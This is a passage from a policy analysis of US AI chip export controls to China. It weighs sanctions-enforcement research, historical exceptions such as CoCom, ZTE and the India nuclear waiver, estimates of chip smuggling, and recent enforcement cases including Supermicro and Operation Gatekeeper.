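This approach works less well against a company with little to lose. If a trading company has $300,000 in the bank and its owners can dissolve it and start another, an $8 million fine is no worse for them than a $500,000 one. Penalising a large chip distributor may therefore push smuggling towards small ones.

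Early and Peterson, in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, argue that frequent and severe American penalties lead companies in third countries to avoid trade with US targets, including trade that the sanctions allow. Such caution would help enforce chip controls, because BIS officials cannot inspect every resale. A dealer in Singapore who fears US penalties might refuse a doubtful order. But dealers could also refuse to supply legitimate data-centre operators.

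The number of rules is a poor indication of how strictly a government enforces them. *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (Early and Preble, 2021) reports that in President Trump's first term, the United States added over a thousand sanctions designations a year, almost double the rate under Obama, but took significantly fewer formal actions against violators. A company that followed the enforcement cases might have concluded that the risk was falling, even though the announcements suggested it was rising. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* describes the link between a sanction's economic cost to the target and its success as one of the strongest findings in the field. Lax enforcement therefore reduces the economic pressure on the target as well as the government's reputation for enforcing its sanctions.

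### Why other governments join, and why they leave

Sanctions hurt a target less if it can buy the same goods elsewhere. Lisa Martin argued in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that other governments are more willing to join when the leading sender bears heavy costs. A sender that gives up its own sales shows that it is serious and is not trying to shift the burden to its partners or win their customers. International institutions also help, because a government that abandons sanctions they back damages its standing in other dealings.

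Martin's argument applies to compute controls more directly than most research on coercion does, because allies must decide whether to restrict exports under both sanctions and compute controls. It may also explain why allies would resent an exception that only American companies can use, especially one that gives Washington a share of the sales.

Allies may find it easier to agree on sanctions than to enforce them. Drezner (2000) asked whether multilateral sanctions fail because governments cannot reach agreements or because nobody can enforce them. His results pointed strongly to enforcement. Private companies tried to profit by evading the sanctions, and governments backed away from their commitments once the sanctions were in place.

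In Drezner's account, a leading sender tries to hold the others to an agreement. With the H200, the leading sender, the United States, relaxed the rule itself. An ally that wants to resume some sales could cite the American decision as a precedent, and Washington would find it awkward to object. The strength of that precedent depends on how similar the ally's products are to those Washington has allowed. A Dutch lithography machine helps China make chips for years, so The Hague could accept the H200 sales and still see good reason to refuse to sell the machine.

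### Who gets the exemptions?

When officials have discretion over exemptions, political influence may affect who receives them. The best evidence comes from tariffs. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines requests for exemption from the tariffs that the United States began to impose on Chinese goods in July 2018. The Office of the US Trade Representative could exempt a product if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, no substitute was available outside China, or the product was not strategically important to Beijing. It approved 1,022 of the 7,015 requests in the sample, or 14.6 percent.

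The researchers matched each request to the company's campaign contributions and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle. They chose that period because nobody expected the tariffs then, so the companies could hardly have been donating to influence them. Requests that met the official criteria were more likely to succeed, but political spending mattered too. The researchers measured this spending relative to the company's size and estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

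| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Contributions to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Contributions to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying expenditure | +2.15 percentage points |

The additional Republican contributions would raise a company's chance of approval from the average of 14.6 percent to about 18.5 percent. Fotak's team estimates that the administration would have approved about 928 requests, instead of 1,022, if companies had had no political connections. The difference of 94 understates the distortion because it subtracts the approvals that some companies lost from those that others gained.

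Lobbying can be a legitimate way to inform officials. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, modelled the tariff suspensions Congress granted between 1999 and 2006 as a process in which companies use messages and lobbying expenditure to show legislators how much protection is worth to them. Nvidia could similarly give BIS information that officials need about its chips. The penalty for giving to Democrats is much harder to explain this way, since donating to the opposition does not weaken a company's evidence about a tariff. Fotak's team concludes that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents.

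Investors seem to have learned to predict the government's decisions partly from political ties, despite the published criteria. When companies whose donations leaned less towards Republicans than the median won an approval, their share price rose by about 2.2 percent over five days, relative to what the market would predict. The price did not rise for companies that leaned more towards Republicans, presumably because investors had already expected the approval. The groups were small, with 85 and 169 approvals respectively, but the result bears directly on credibility.

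Fotak and colleagues found a different outcome in a separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs. Across 14,671 requests from listed companies, they found no relationship between political spending and approval. The Commerce Department ran the programme, posted requests publicly and allowed objections, and an inspector general oversaw it. Fotak and colleagues attribute the difference to this transparency and oversight. That is plausible, but the department approved nearly 89 percent of the requests in the sample, which left less room for political favour to affect decisions. The two programmes also covered different products and applied different tests, so the comparison cannot show that oversight alone kept politics out.

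The first Trump administration ran both programmes. In a Cato Institute brief, the same researchers wrote that they were only then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration processed. They also could not observe every political tie, and some of those they missed may have been the most important.

No comparable statistical study of licences under sanctions or export controls appears to exist, partly because researchers would need data on refusals as well as approvals, and licensing decisions are confidential. Even the chip records that Congress released in November 2026 would not support the same analysis, since they cover 21 approved applications for the products of two suppliers. The tariff research shows that an agency can generally apply its stated criteria and still favour its friends in some cases, but it does not show that Nvidia obtained its licences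 through political favour. BIS belongs to the department that ran the steel programme, but its chip licensing lacks the public requests and objections that may have protected that programme.

### What carries over when there is nothing to concede

Most of these studies count a sanction as a success if the target changes its policy. A refusal to sell Blackwell chips comes with no demand for a policy change, so Peterson's finding does not imply that backing down on one chip makes refusing to sell another less effective.

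When Washington asks for rare-earth magnets in return for chips, it is making a demand, and an unbroken record of toughness may not be enough to secure them. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that coercion also requires a credible assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. They cite an earlier study of 15 prominent cases of American coercion that found no complete success, despite American power. If Washington always tightens its controls, Beijing has little reason to make concessions. Keeping a promise to license the H20 could make American assurances more credible while weakening the belief that chip rules are beyond negotiation.

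BIS's November 2026 warning to countries that tolerate chip smuggling is the closest match to an ordinary sanction threat. In it, BIS makes a demand and threatens a penalty, and the governments it addresses can watch how Washington treats their neighbours. Peterson's results suggest that if Malaysia ignored the warning and Washington did not penalise it, Thailand would be less likely to comply.

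## What happened when earlier export controls were traded away or waived?

Governments have granted exceptions to export controls since the early Cold War. Five cases resemble the chip licences closely enough to be useful comparisons: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, American satellites launched on Chinese rockets, the rescue of the telecoms company ZTE, the licences to supply Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and the nuclear waiver for India. In each case, the general rule stayed in force after the exception, so we can examine how the exception affected it.

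### CoCom: hundreds of exceptions a year

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members eventually included Japan and almost all of NATO. CoCom was based on an informal agreement rather than a treaty, and it had no power to punish members that broke the rules. Members drew up lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries, including dual-use products such as computers and machine tools. A company that wanted to sell a listed product for civilian use could ask its government to seek a one-off exception. Representatives met every week in Paris to consider these requests, and any member could block one.

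Members of CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War, rarely refused requests for exceptions. They turned down 12 of the 1,380 requests they considered in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. The number of items on the control list fell slightly, from 161 in 1965 to 149 in 1976.

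American companies obtained 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions that CoCom approved between 1971 and 1975, or 49 percent, probably because they led the world in computers. Yet the US government was also the strictest judge of requests, and objected to 30 of the 31 that failed in 1977. Europeans called this hypocrisy, and some suspected Washington of delaying their companies' applications so that American firms could reach the customer first. A panel that visited Europe and Asia looked for evidence that the United States had used the procedure for unfair commercial advantage and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). The American share was also smaller by value, about a quarter of the exceptions approved in 1977.

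The suspicion persisted partly because CoCom kept its reasoning secret and partly because US policy was erratic. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they found such changes bewildering. American officials had little guidance, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1979) found that staff in many agencies struggled to decide what to control and when to license an exception.

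### How exceptions held CoCom together

The Battle Act, a US law of 1951, threatened to end American aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Washington never carried out the threat. When an ally wanted to make such a sale, American officials could agree to an exception in CoCom, which gave the president grounds to certify that aid should continue. The exceptions let Washington avoid punishing governments whose cooperation the embargo needed, without showing that it was unwilling to enforce the law.

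CoCom also let a member government make a sale the others had refused if it declared a national interest. Members used this option about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they kept awkward cases out of the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

In the computer trade with China, an exception could produce agreement as well as sales. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes two applications from 1975. The American company Burroughs wanted to sell China a large general-purpose computer, the B-7700. The US government refused because the machine had many possible uses and China would not accept inspections to check that the army wasn't using it. The French subsidiary of Control Data, another American company, wanted to sell an equally sophisticated machine, the Cyber 172, for processing surveys of offshore oil fields. After about 17 months, the parties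 agreed that a technician would work at the Chinese site for a year and a half, and the United States withdrew its objection.

Gong argues that such negotiations gave CoCom's members a shared view of the risk from China. The negotiations also weakened the embargo. In late 1978 the Japanese government reluctantly approved a West German computer sale because it had no compelling reason to object, and complained that Washington and London put diplomacy ahead of CoCom's procedures. But a stricter CoCom would not necessarily have stopped the trade. In 1972 France had bypassed the committee by selling China a missile-tracking instrument through a Swiss subsidiary.

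It is hard to trace military harm specifically to the exceptions. In 1978, after a decade of growing exceptions, a Pentagon official who had run its export-control work estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) cite this estimate in *Hard Then, Harder Now* but think that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology may have mattered more than the controls. Soviet planners could also steal or smuggle what they could not buy. The CIA concluded in the early 1980s that weak enforcement had helped them catch up in military electronics faster than expected.

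### No exceptions for Moscow

Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991) describes CoCom as "semi-moribund" during the détente of the 1970s. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the committee's members agreed to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration paid to modernise CoCom's headquarters and pressed the allies to follow its lists. In 1982 ministers met for the first time in 25 years. By 1987 the National Academies panel judged CoCom reasonably effective and much more reliable than it had been a few years before.

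The embargo could still be repaired after thousands of exceptions. Once its members agreed again about the threat, they tightened it within a few years. They also gave China better treatment while the ban on exceptions for Moscow stood, and in 1985 they agreed to process requests for China faster.

CoCom came under greater strain when Washington acted alone and refused to compromise. In response to martial law in Poland, the Reagan administration restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American parts. Britain and France passed measures forbidding companies on their territory to comply. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the episode "poisoned the well" for years, because other members stopped distinguishing between CoCom's aims and American foreign policy. Afterwards,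 no CoCom country agreed to make intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use exports. The episode suggests that allies can also lose faith in a control when the country leading it is too rigid.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure happened while the ban on exceptions was in force. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could make submarine propellers about nine metres across smoother and therefore quieter. CoCom prohibited the sale of machines that could move a cutting tool along three or more axes at once. These machines had nine, but the company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control them and similarly misled its own government.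 In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

This was fraud, and nobody had granted an exception, so the case better supports a warning about enforcement than one against concessions, though it is sometimes told as the latter. The allies investigated and found that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with toolmakers in four other NATO countries to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) says that few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their laws properly. One could argue that the easy exceptions of those years had taught companies not to take the list seriously, but no one seems to have shown this. The National Academies panel thought that an overlong list had that effect.

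Japan eventually punished Toshiba Machine severely, barring it from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million in sales. The two illegal deals had brought in $28.1 million. If the company had expected that penalty and put the chance of getting caught at more than 28 percent, it would have expected to lose more sales than it gained. Executives evidently thought the risk was much lower, or expected a lighter punishment.

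Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be useful. The political effect is clearer. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and both houses voted for sanctions against the companies, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Wallerstein and Snyder say the scandal ended any serious attempt to relax export controls under Reagan.

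CoCom lasted until 1994, by which time the Soviet bloc it had been created to weaken no longer existed. Lipson (1999) attributes CoCom's dissolution to worries about competitiveness, resentment of American dominance and a wish to help market reform in Russia and its neighbours.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-made satellites. Manufacturers and their customers wanted more launch options than the United States and Europe offered. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress banned such exports unless the president waived the ban, which presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton did repeatedly. The danger was that China's launch rockets used much of the same technology as its nuclear missiles. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology and found that six were the same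 in both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted outside confirmation of the cause, so Loral chaired a committee of engineers from several satellite companies. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, and gave them its findings before Loral had consulted the State Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003), a history of the satellite exports, at least three classified studies found serious cause for concern, and the Pentagon concluded in its study that the help had harmed US national security. Loral replied that the Chinese had themselves traced the fault to a defective solder joint. Hughes, another satellite maker, had gone further after an explosion in 1995. The Pentagon found that Hughes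 had given the Chinese enough know-how to correct flaws in how they modelled the stresses on a rocket.

China then reported 28 successful launches in a row. If one launch in ten had been failing before, the chance of such a run by luck would have been about 5 percent, so the rockets had probably improved. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the American companies. The admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific thought any help had improved China's missiles "only incrementally".

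The Clinton administration's transfer of commercial satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department took effect in November 1996, about six months after Loral's committee had met the Chinese. Critics blamed the transfer, but it came too late to explain that episode. They did have a point about Commerce, which already licensed some satellites. One of its licensing officers had cleared Hughes's 1995 analysis for release without consulting State or the Pentagon. Defence Department monitors also missed three launches in 1995 and 1996, because officials had tied monitoring to State Department licences, which those satellites did not need.

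The waiver that most damaged trust came in February 1998, when Clinton approved another Loral satellite for China while the Justice Department was investigating the company. His national security adviser had told him that Justice thought a waiver could seriously harm any prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. The head of Justice's campaign-finance task force reportedly found no evidence that the donations had corruptly influenced the decision. In 2002 Justice closed the case without charges, and Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million the next year.

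In 1998, without waiting for the verdict, Congress ordered the return of satellites to the State Department's munitions list, which treats them like weapons, from March 1999. The change covered exports to every country, so an American company needed arms-export approval even to sell a communications satellite to France. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, which customers could launch wherever they liked. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later estimated that American makers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. That figure comes from an interested party, and the telecoms crash of 2001 would have hurt sales under any rules. But the Washington Free Beacon's *The Star Fighters* reported that the Pentagon itself eventually asked Congress to restore the president's power to decide how to control satellites. Congress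 agreed in a law of January 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China.

### ZTE: a ban that lasted three months

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran, and also settled charges over shipments to North Korea. It paid $892 million and promised to discipline the employees responsible. BIS later found that ZTE had lied about the discipline and had paid most of those employees their bonuses. In April 2018, BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within four weeks it announced it had stopped its main operations.

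Xi Jinping appealed to President Trump, who wrote on social media in May that the two were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he added. In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million held in escrow, a new board and senior management, and ten years of oversight by American-chosen compliance monitors. The ban ended in July. Lind and Mastanduno write that Trump rescinded the order after a personal request from Xi.

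Defenders could say that ZTE had exchanged one punishment for another harsh one, since it paid over a billion dollars and lost its leadership. Regulators often settle with offenders, but this settlement was unusual because a foreign head of state had asked for it and Trump publicly linked it to a trade deal. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law.

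It's unclear what Washington got besides the money and the monitors. The American chip designer Qualcomm needed Beijing's approval to buy NXP, a Dutch competitor. The approval never came, so Qualcomm abandoned the purchase less than two weeks after the ban ended. The two countries had begun imposing tariffs on each other earlier that month.

Washington used export controls against a Chinese company again after ZTE's reprieve. In May 2019 it put Huawei, a much larger company, on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But Beijing had reason to think that this restriction was negotiable too, and a month later, after meeting Xi in Osaka, Trump said that American companies could go on selling to Huawei. This is what one would expect if a concession in one case encourages a request in the next, although Xi would surely have raised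 Huawei even without the ZTE reprieve.

The episode also strengthened the argument in China for making its own chips, mainly because the ban had shown that the US government could shut down a major Chinese company in weeks. The reprieve did little to reassure anyone, because it had depended on one conversation between two leaders.

### Licences for companies on the blacklist

Huawei's listing came with a presumption of denial, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, joined the list in December 2020. American suppliers could still apply for licences, but few outsiders knew how many they received until October 2021, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures that its senior Republican, Michael McCaul, had demanded. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. It granted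 69 percent of applications for Huawei and over 90 percent for SMIC. A larger release of chip licences followed in 2026.

These totals caused an uproar, but they were larger than the actual trade. Huawei said it had bought about $11 billion of American components in 2018, before the restrictions, so the licences would have covered more than five years of purchases at that rate. The Commerce Department said companies used only about half of their licences.

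The approvals also followed a policy that BIS had published. For Huawei, BIS kept the presumption of denial for technology that could support 5G networks and phones, and judged many older products case by case. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent in 2021 because it could no longer get advanced chips made abroad for its phones. The control seriously damaged Huawei even while officials were granting exceptions with a nominal value of tens of billions of dollars.

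BIS set a presumption of denial for SMIC only on equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, the most advanced generations at the time. Few tools met that description, because chip factories use many of the same machines for several generations. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Some of the licensed equipment may have helped to make it, but the published figures don't identify the machines, and SMIC had also bought tools before its listing. If the licences did contribute, the fault was in the criteria themselves, since BIS seems to have applied them much as written.

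Companies could not rely on their licences. BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and in May 2024 it revoked some of the remaining licences to supply Huawei, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm.

### The nuclear waiver for India

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear trade by consensus. From 1992 its members were not supposed to sell reactors or fuel to a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused to allow this.

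The George W. Bush administration wanted India as a partner in Asia and hoped to sell it reactors. In 2005 it promised to seek an exception for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and place 14 of 22 under inspection, to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and to control its own nuclear exports. Congress set conditions for American nuclear trade with India by law in 2006. The group's 45 members approved the waiver in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stronger assurances. Critics objected that India had received the main benefit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it, and could now import fuel for power stations and save its own uranium for bombs.

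China's conduct afterwards is the usual evidence that the waiver weakened the rule. Around 2010 it went ahead with two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty, and it later built two larger ones near Karachi. It did not ask the group for an exception. But China had been building reactors at Chashma since the 1990s, and it defended the new ones there by saying that an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004 already covered them. It did not claim that the waiver for India had made the rule void. The waiver's most likely effect was to make American objections easier to ignore. Pakistan's response is easier to trace to the India deal, which it cited among its reasons for blocking talks, from 2009, on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

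There is also some evidence that the waiver kept India's suppliers within the group's rules. In 2001 Russia had shipped fuel to an Indian power station by claiming a safety exemption that nearly all the other members rejected. After 2008 the rules allowed such sales. The group tightened its guidelines on the most sensitive technology, enrichment and reprocessing, in 2011. When India applied to join in 2016, China and others insisted on agreeing criteria first, and India stayed out. American companies gained little and built no reactors in India for more than 15 years after the waiver.

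### Exceptions that lasted and exceptions that did not

| Exception | Decided by | Basis | In return for | What became of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1970s | All members | Confidential criteria | Limits on use in some cases | Tightened in 1980; ended with the Cold War |
| Satellites, 1989–98 | US president | Case-by-case waivers | Access to cheap launches | Congress extended it to all countries |
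| ZTE, 2018 | US president | Bargain | Penalty, new management, monitors | Ban on ZTE ended; controls on others grew |
| Huawei and SMIC | BIS and other agencies | Published technical lines, with discretion | Nothing beyond the sales | Tightened from 2022 |
| India, 2008 | All members | Bargain with written commitments | Inspections and policy promises | Survived; China sold reactors to Pakistan |

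None of these exceptions destroyed the underlying control. This is evidence against the strongest warnings about the H200, but it is weaker than it seems, because historians write about regimes that lasted long enough to leave records. The cases also don't show that exceptions are harmless. Some exceptions changed what others thought it reasonable to ask for or refuse. Europeans resented American computer sales, Xi got a second hearing over Huawei, and Pakistan used the India deal to justify its own refusal.

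Exceptions lasted longer when all the suppliers had approved them. CoCom's procedure operated for four decades, and India's waiver still stands after 18 years. Presidents made the satellite and ZTE exceptions on their own authority, and Congress ended the first and came close to undoing the second. Agreement may be only part of the reason, since governments more easily approve exceptions that few people oppose, and those might have lasted anyway. But many governments had objections to India's waiver, and the years of negotiation gave the United States time to win over both the other suppliers and Congress.

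Published criteria helped less than one might expect. The criterion BIS set for Huawei seems to have protected what mattered most, but the one for SMIC had a loophole. CoCom had criteria but kept its decisions secret, so members imagined bad motives behind each other's objections. The National Academies panel proposed keeping a file of past decisions for members to consult and releasing some details to companies after perhaps six months.

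Only ZTE's exception brought the government money, and that money was a penalty for breaking the law. No government in the five cases took a percentage of the sales it allowed, so they offer no direct evidence about the 25 percent charge. In other respects, the H200 licences most resemble the satellite waivers. A president allowed the sales without involving allies or seeking a vote in Congress, and some of his critics suspect that he favoured a company he liked. Members of Congress are already proposing to review such licences themselves. When Congress acted against the satellite makers, it restricted their sales to France as well as to China, so a similar response to the H200 licences could affect Nvidia's sales outside China.

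## Are the chip controls enforced consistently enough to deter?

A dealer with no scruples will smuggle chips if the extra gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Since mid-2025 US authorities have brought much larger cases, so the penalties look more serious. The chance of getting caught is harder to judge. BIS has suspended one of its rules twice, left another unenforced for 18 months, and changed with three days' notice what foreign data centres may do.

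### How many chips are smuggled?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, gives the fullest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the chip that preceded the H200. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

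Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first, with a median of about 530,000, tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up for undiscovered smuggling. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of grey-market vendors inside China by how much each one sells. The rough agreement is encouraging, although both estimates probably rely on some of the same chips and news reports.

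The first estimate depends heavily on two cases. The known allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90 percent of these are chips that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted or that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The estimate also depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and treated anything from 10 percent to at least 60 percent as plausible. Before any discount for doubtful allegations, a detection rate of 25 percent implies a total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and 60 percent implies 470,000.

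Other estimates are somewhat lower but overlap with this one. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year but used part of CNAS's method, so neither estimate independently confirms the other.

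Trade records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods stopping at a third port, and customs totals don't show which chips a server contains. But C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of chip movements in six months of government records, and said its findings "almost certainly understate" the amount diverted.

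Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power is large compared with licensed sales. Nvidia probably sold about 90,000 H200s to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026, and each counts as one H100-equivalent. Smugglers had probably moved at least three times as much computing power into China before that quarter began.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS enforces export controls on every dual-use product, from machine tools to chips. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were allegedly worth $2.5 billion, more than ten times the 2026 budget. BIS had about a dozen officers stationed abroad to check where goods had gone, and in 2025 just one covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

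The agency therefore relies on other governments. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering it (Fortune, 2025). He promised tighter regulation and set up a task force. Washington was asking Malaysia to spend money and political effort enforcing an American rule while Malaysia was trying to attract data centres.

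A bigger budget would help, but a visit to a data centre shows only what is there that day. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced progress on a bill that would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms, such as location checks, for exported chips (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

### Bigger cases, slow punishment

| Date | Defendants | Goods | Result when announced |
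|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence, which makes chip-design software | About $45 million of sales to a Chinese military university | Guilty plea; over $140 million in penalties |
| November 2025 | Four US residents, in Florida | Nvidia chips, including 400 A100s | Criminal charges |
| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper: three men and a Texas company | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | One man and the company pleaded guilty; two men arrested |
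| February 2026 | Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment | About $126 million of equipment for SMIC | $252 million civil penalty |
| March 2026 | A co-founder of Supermicro and two others | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Criminal charges |
| March 2026 | Three people | 750 servers worth about $170 million | Arrests |

The two large penalties, neither of which involved AI chips, should worry established companies. If 30 percent of the revenue from these sales was profit, Applied Materials gained about $38 million and paid $252 million. Breaking the rules would therefore have been unprofitable if it expected more than a 15 percent chance of that penalty. For Cadence, the threshold is about 10 percent. But Cadence made its sales between 2015 and 2021, and Applied Materials shipped its equipment in 2021 and 2022, years before the penalties. An executive whose bonus depends on this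 year's sales may care little about a fine the company pays five years later.

Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a dealer who buys $10 million of them might gain $5 million to $10 million before expenses. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, here $20 million. If money were the dealer's only concern, the penalty would deter him only if he expected at least a 25 to 50 percent chance of paying it. Epoch AI's median detection rate is only at the bottom of that range, and it counts cases that have merely appeared in the news. CNAS found that past smuggling of American technology to China had "rarely resulted in criminal or civil penalties".

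Wilful violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison, which helps deter people whom American police can reach. But a reseller in Shenzhen has little to fear, because selling these chips is legal in China.

The Supermicro case is the most important test. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder, and two colleagues diverted servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. They did not charge Supermicro. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, but Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half did. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the charges became public. Officials can therefore sometimes interrupt a scheme without waiting for a trial, but a secret hold does not deter other dealers.

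### Gatekeeper and the H200

On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an action against a China-linked network that smuggled Nvidia chips. The same day, President Trump said China could buy the H200, one of the smuggled chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm. Officials had seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

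The two decisions are legally consistent. A licensed exporter identifies its buyer, submits the chips for testing and pays the tariff, and Hsu's customers had done none of this. Governments punish unlicensed sales of many goods that are legal to sell with a licence. But prosecutors had presented the chips themselves as a threat to national security, which is harder to argue to a jury when the defendant can point to nearly 580,000 approved H200s, although a defendant who sold Blackwell chips couldn't make that reply.

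The prosecutions continued after the H200 decision, and the largest came three months later, so dealers could not count on the exception to make prosecutors lose interest.

### Megaspeed: suspicion without a verdict

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China. The company has said it complies with export controls. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not inspect, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

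The inquiry became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. She reportedly helped to broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks later.

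In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

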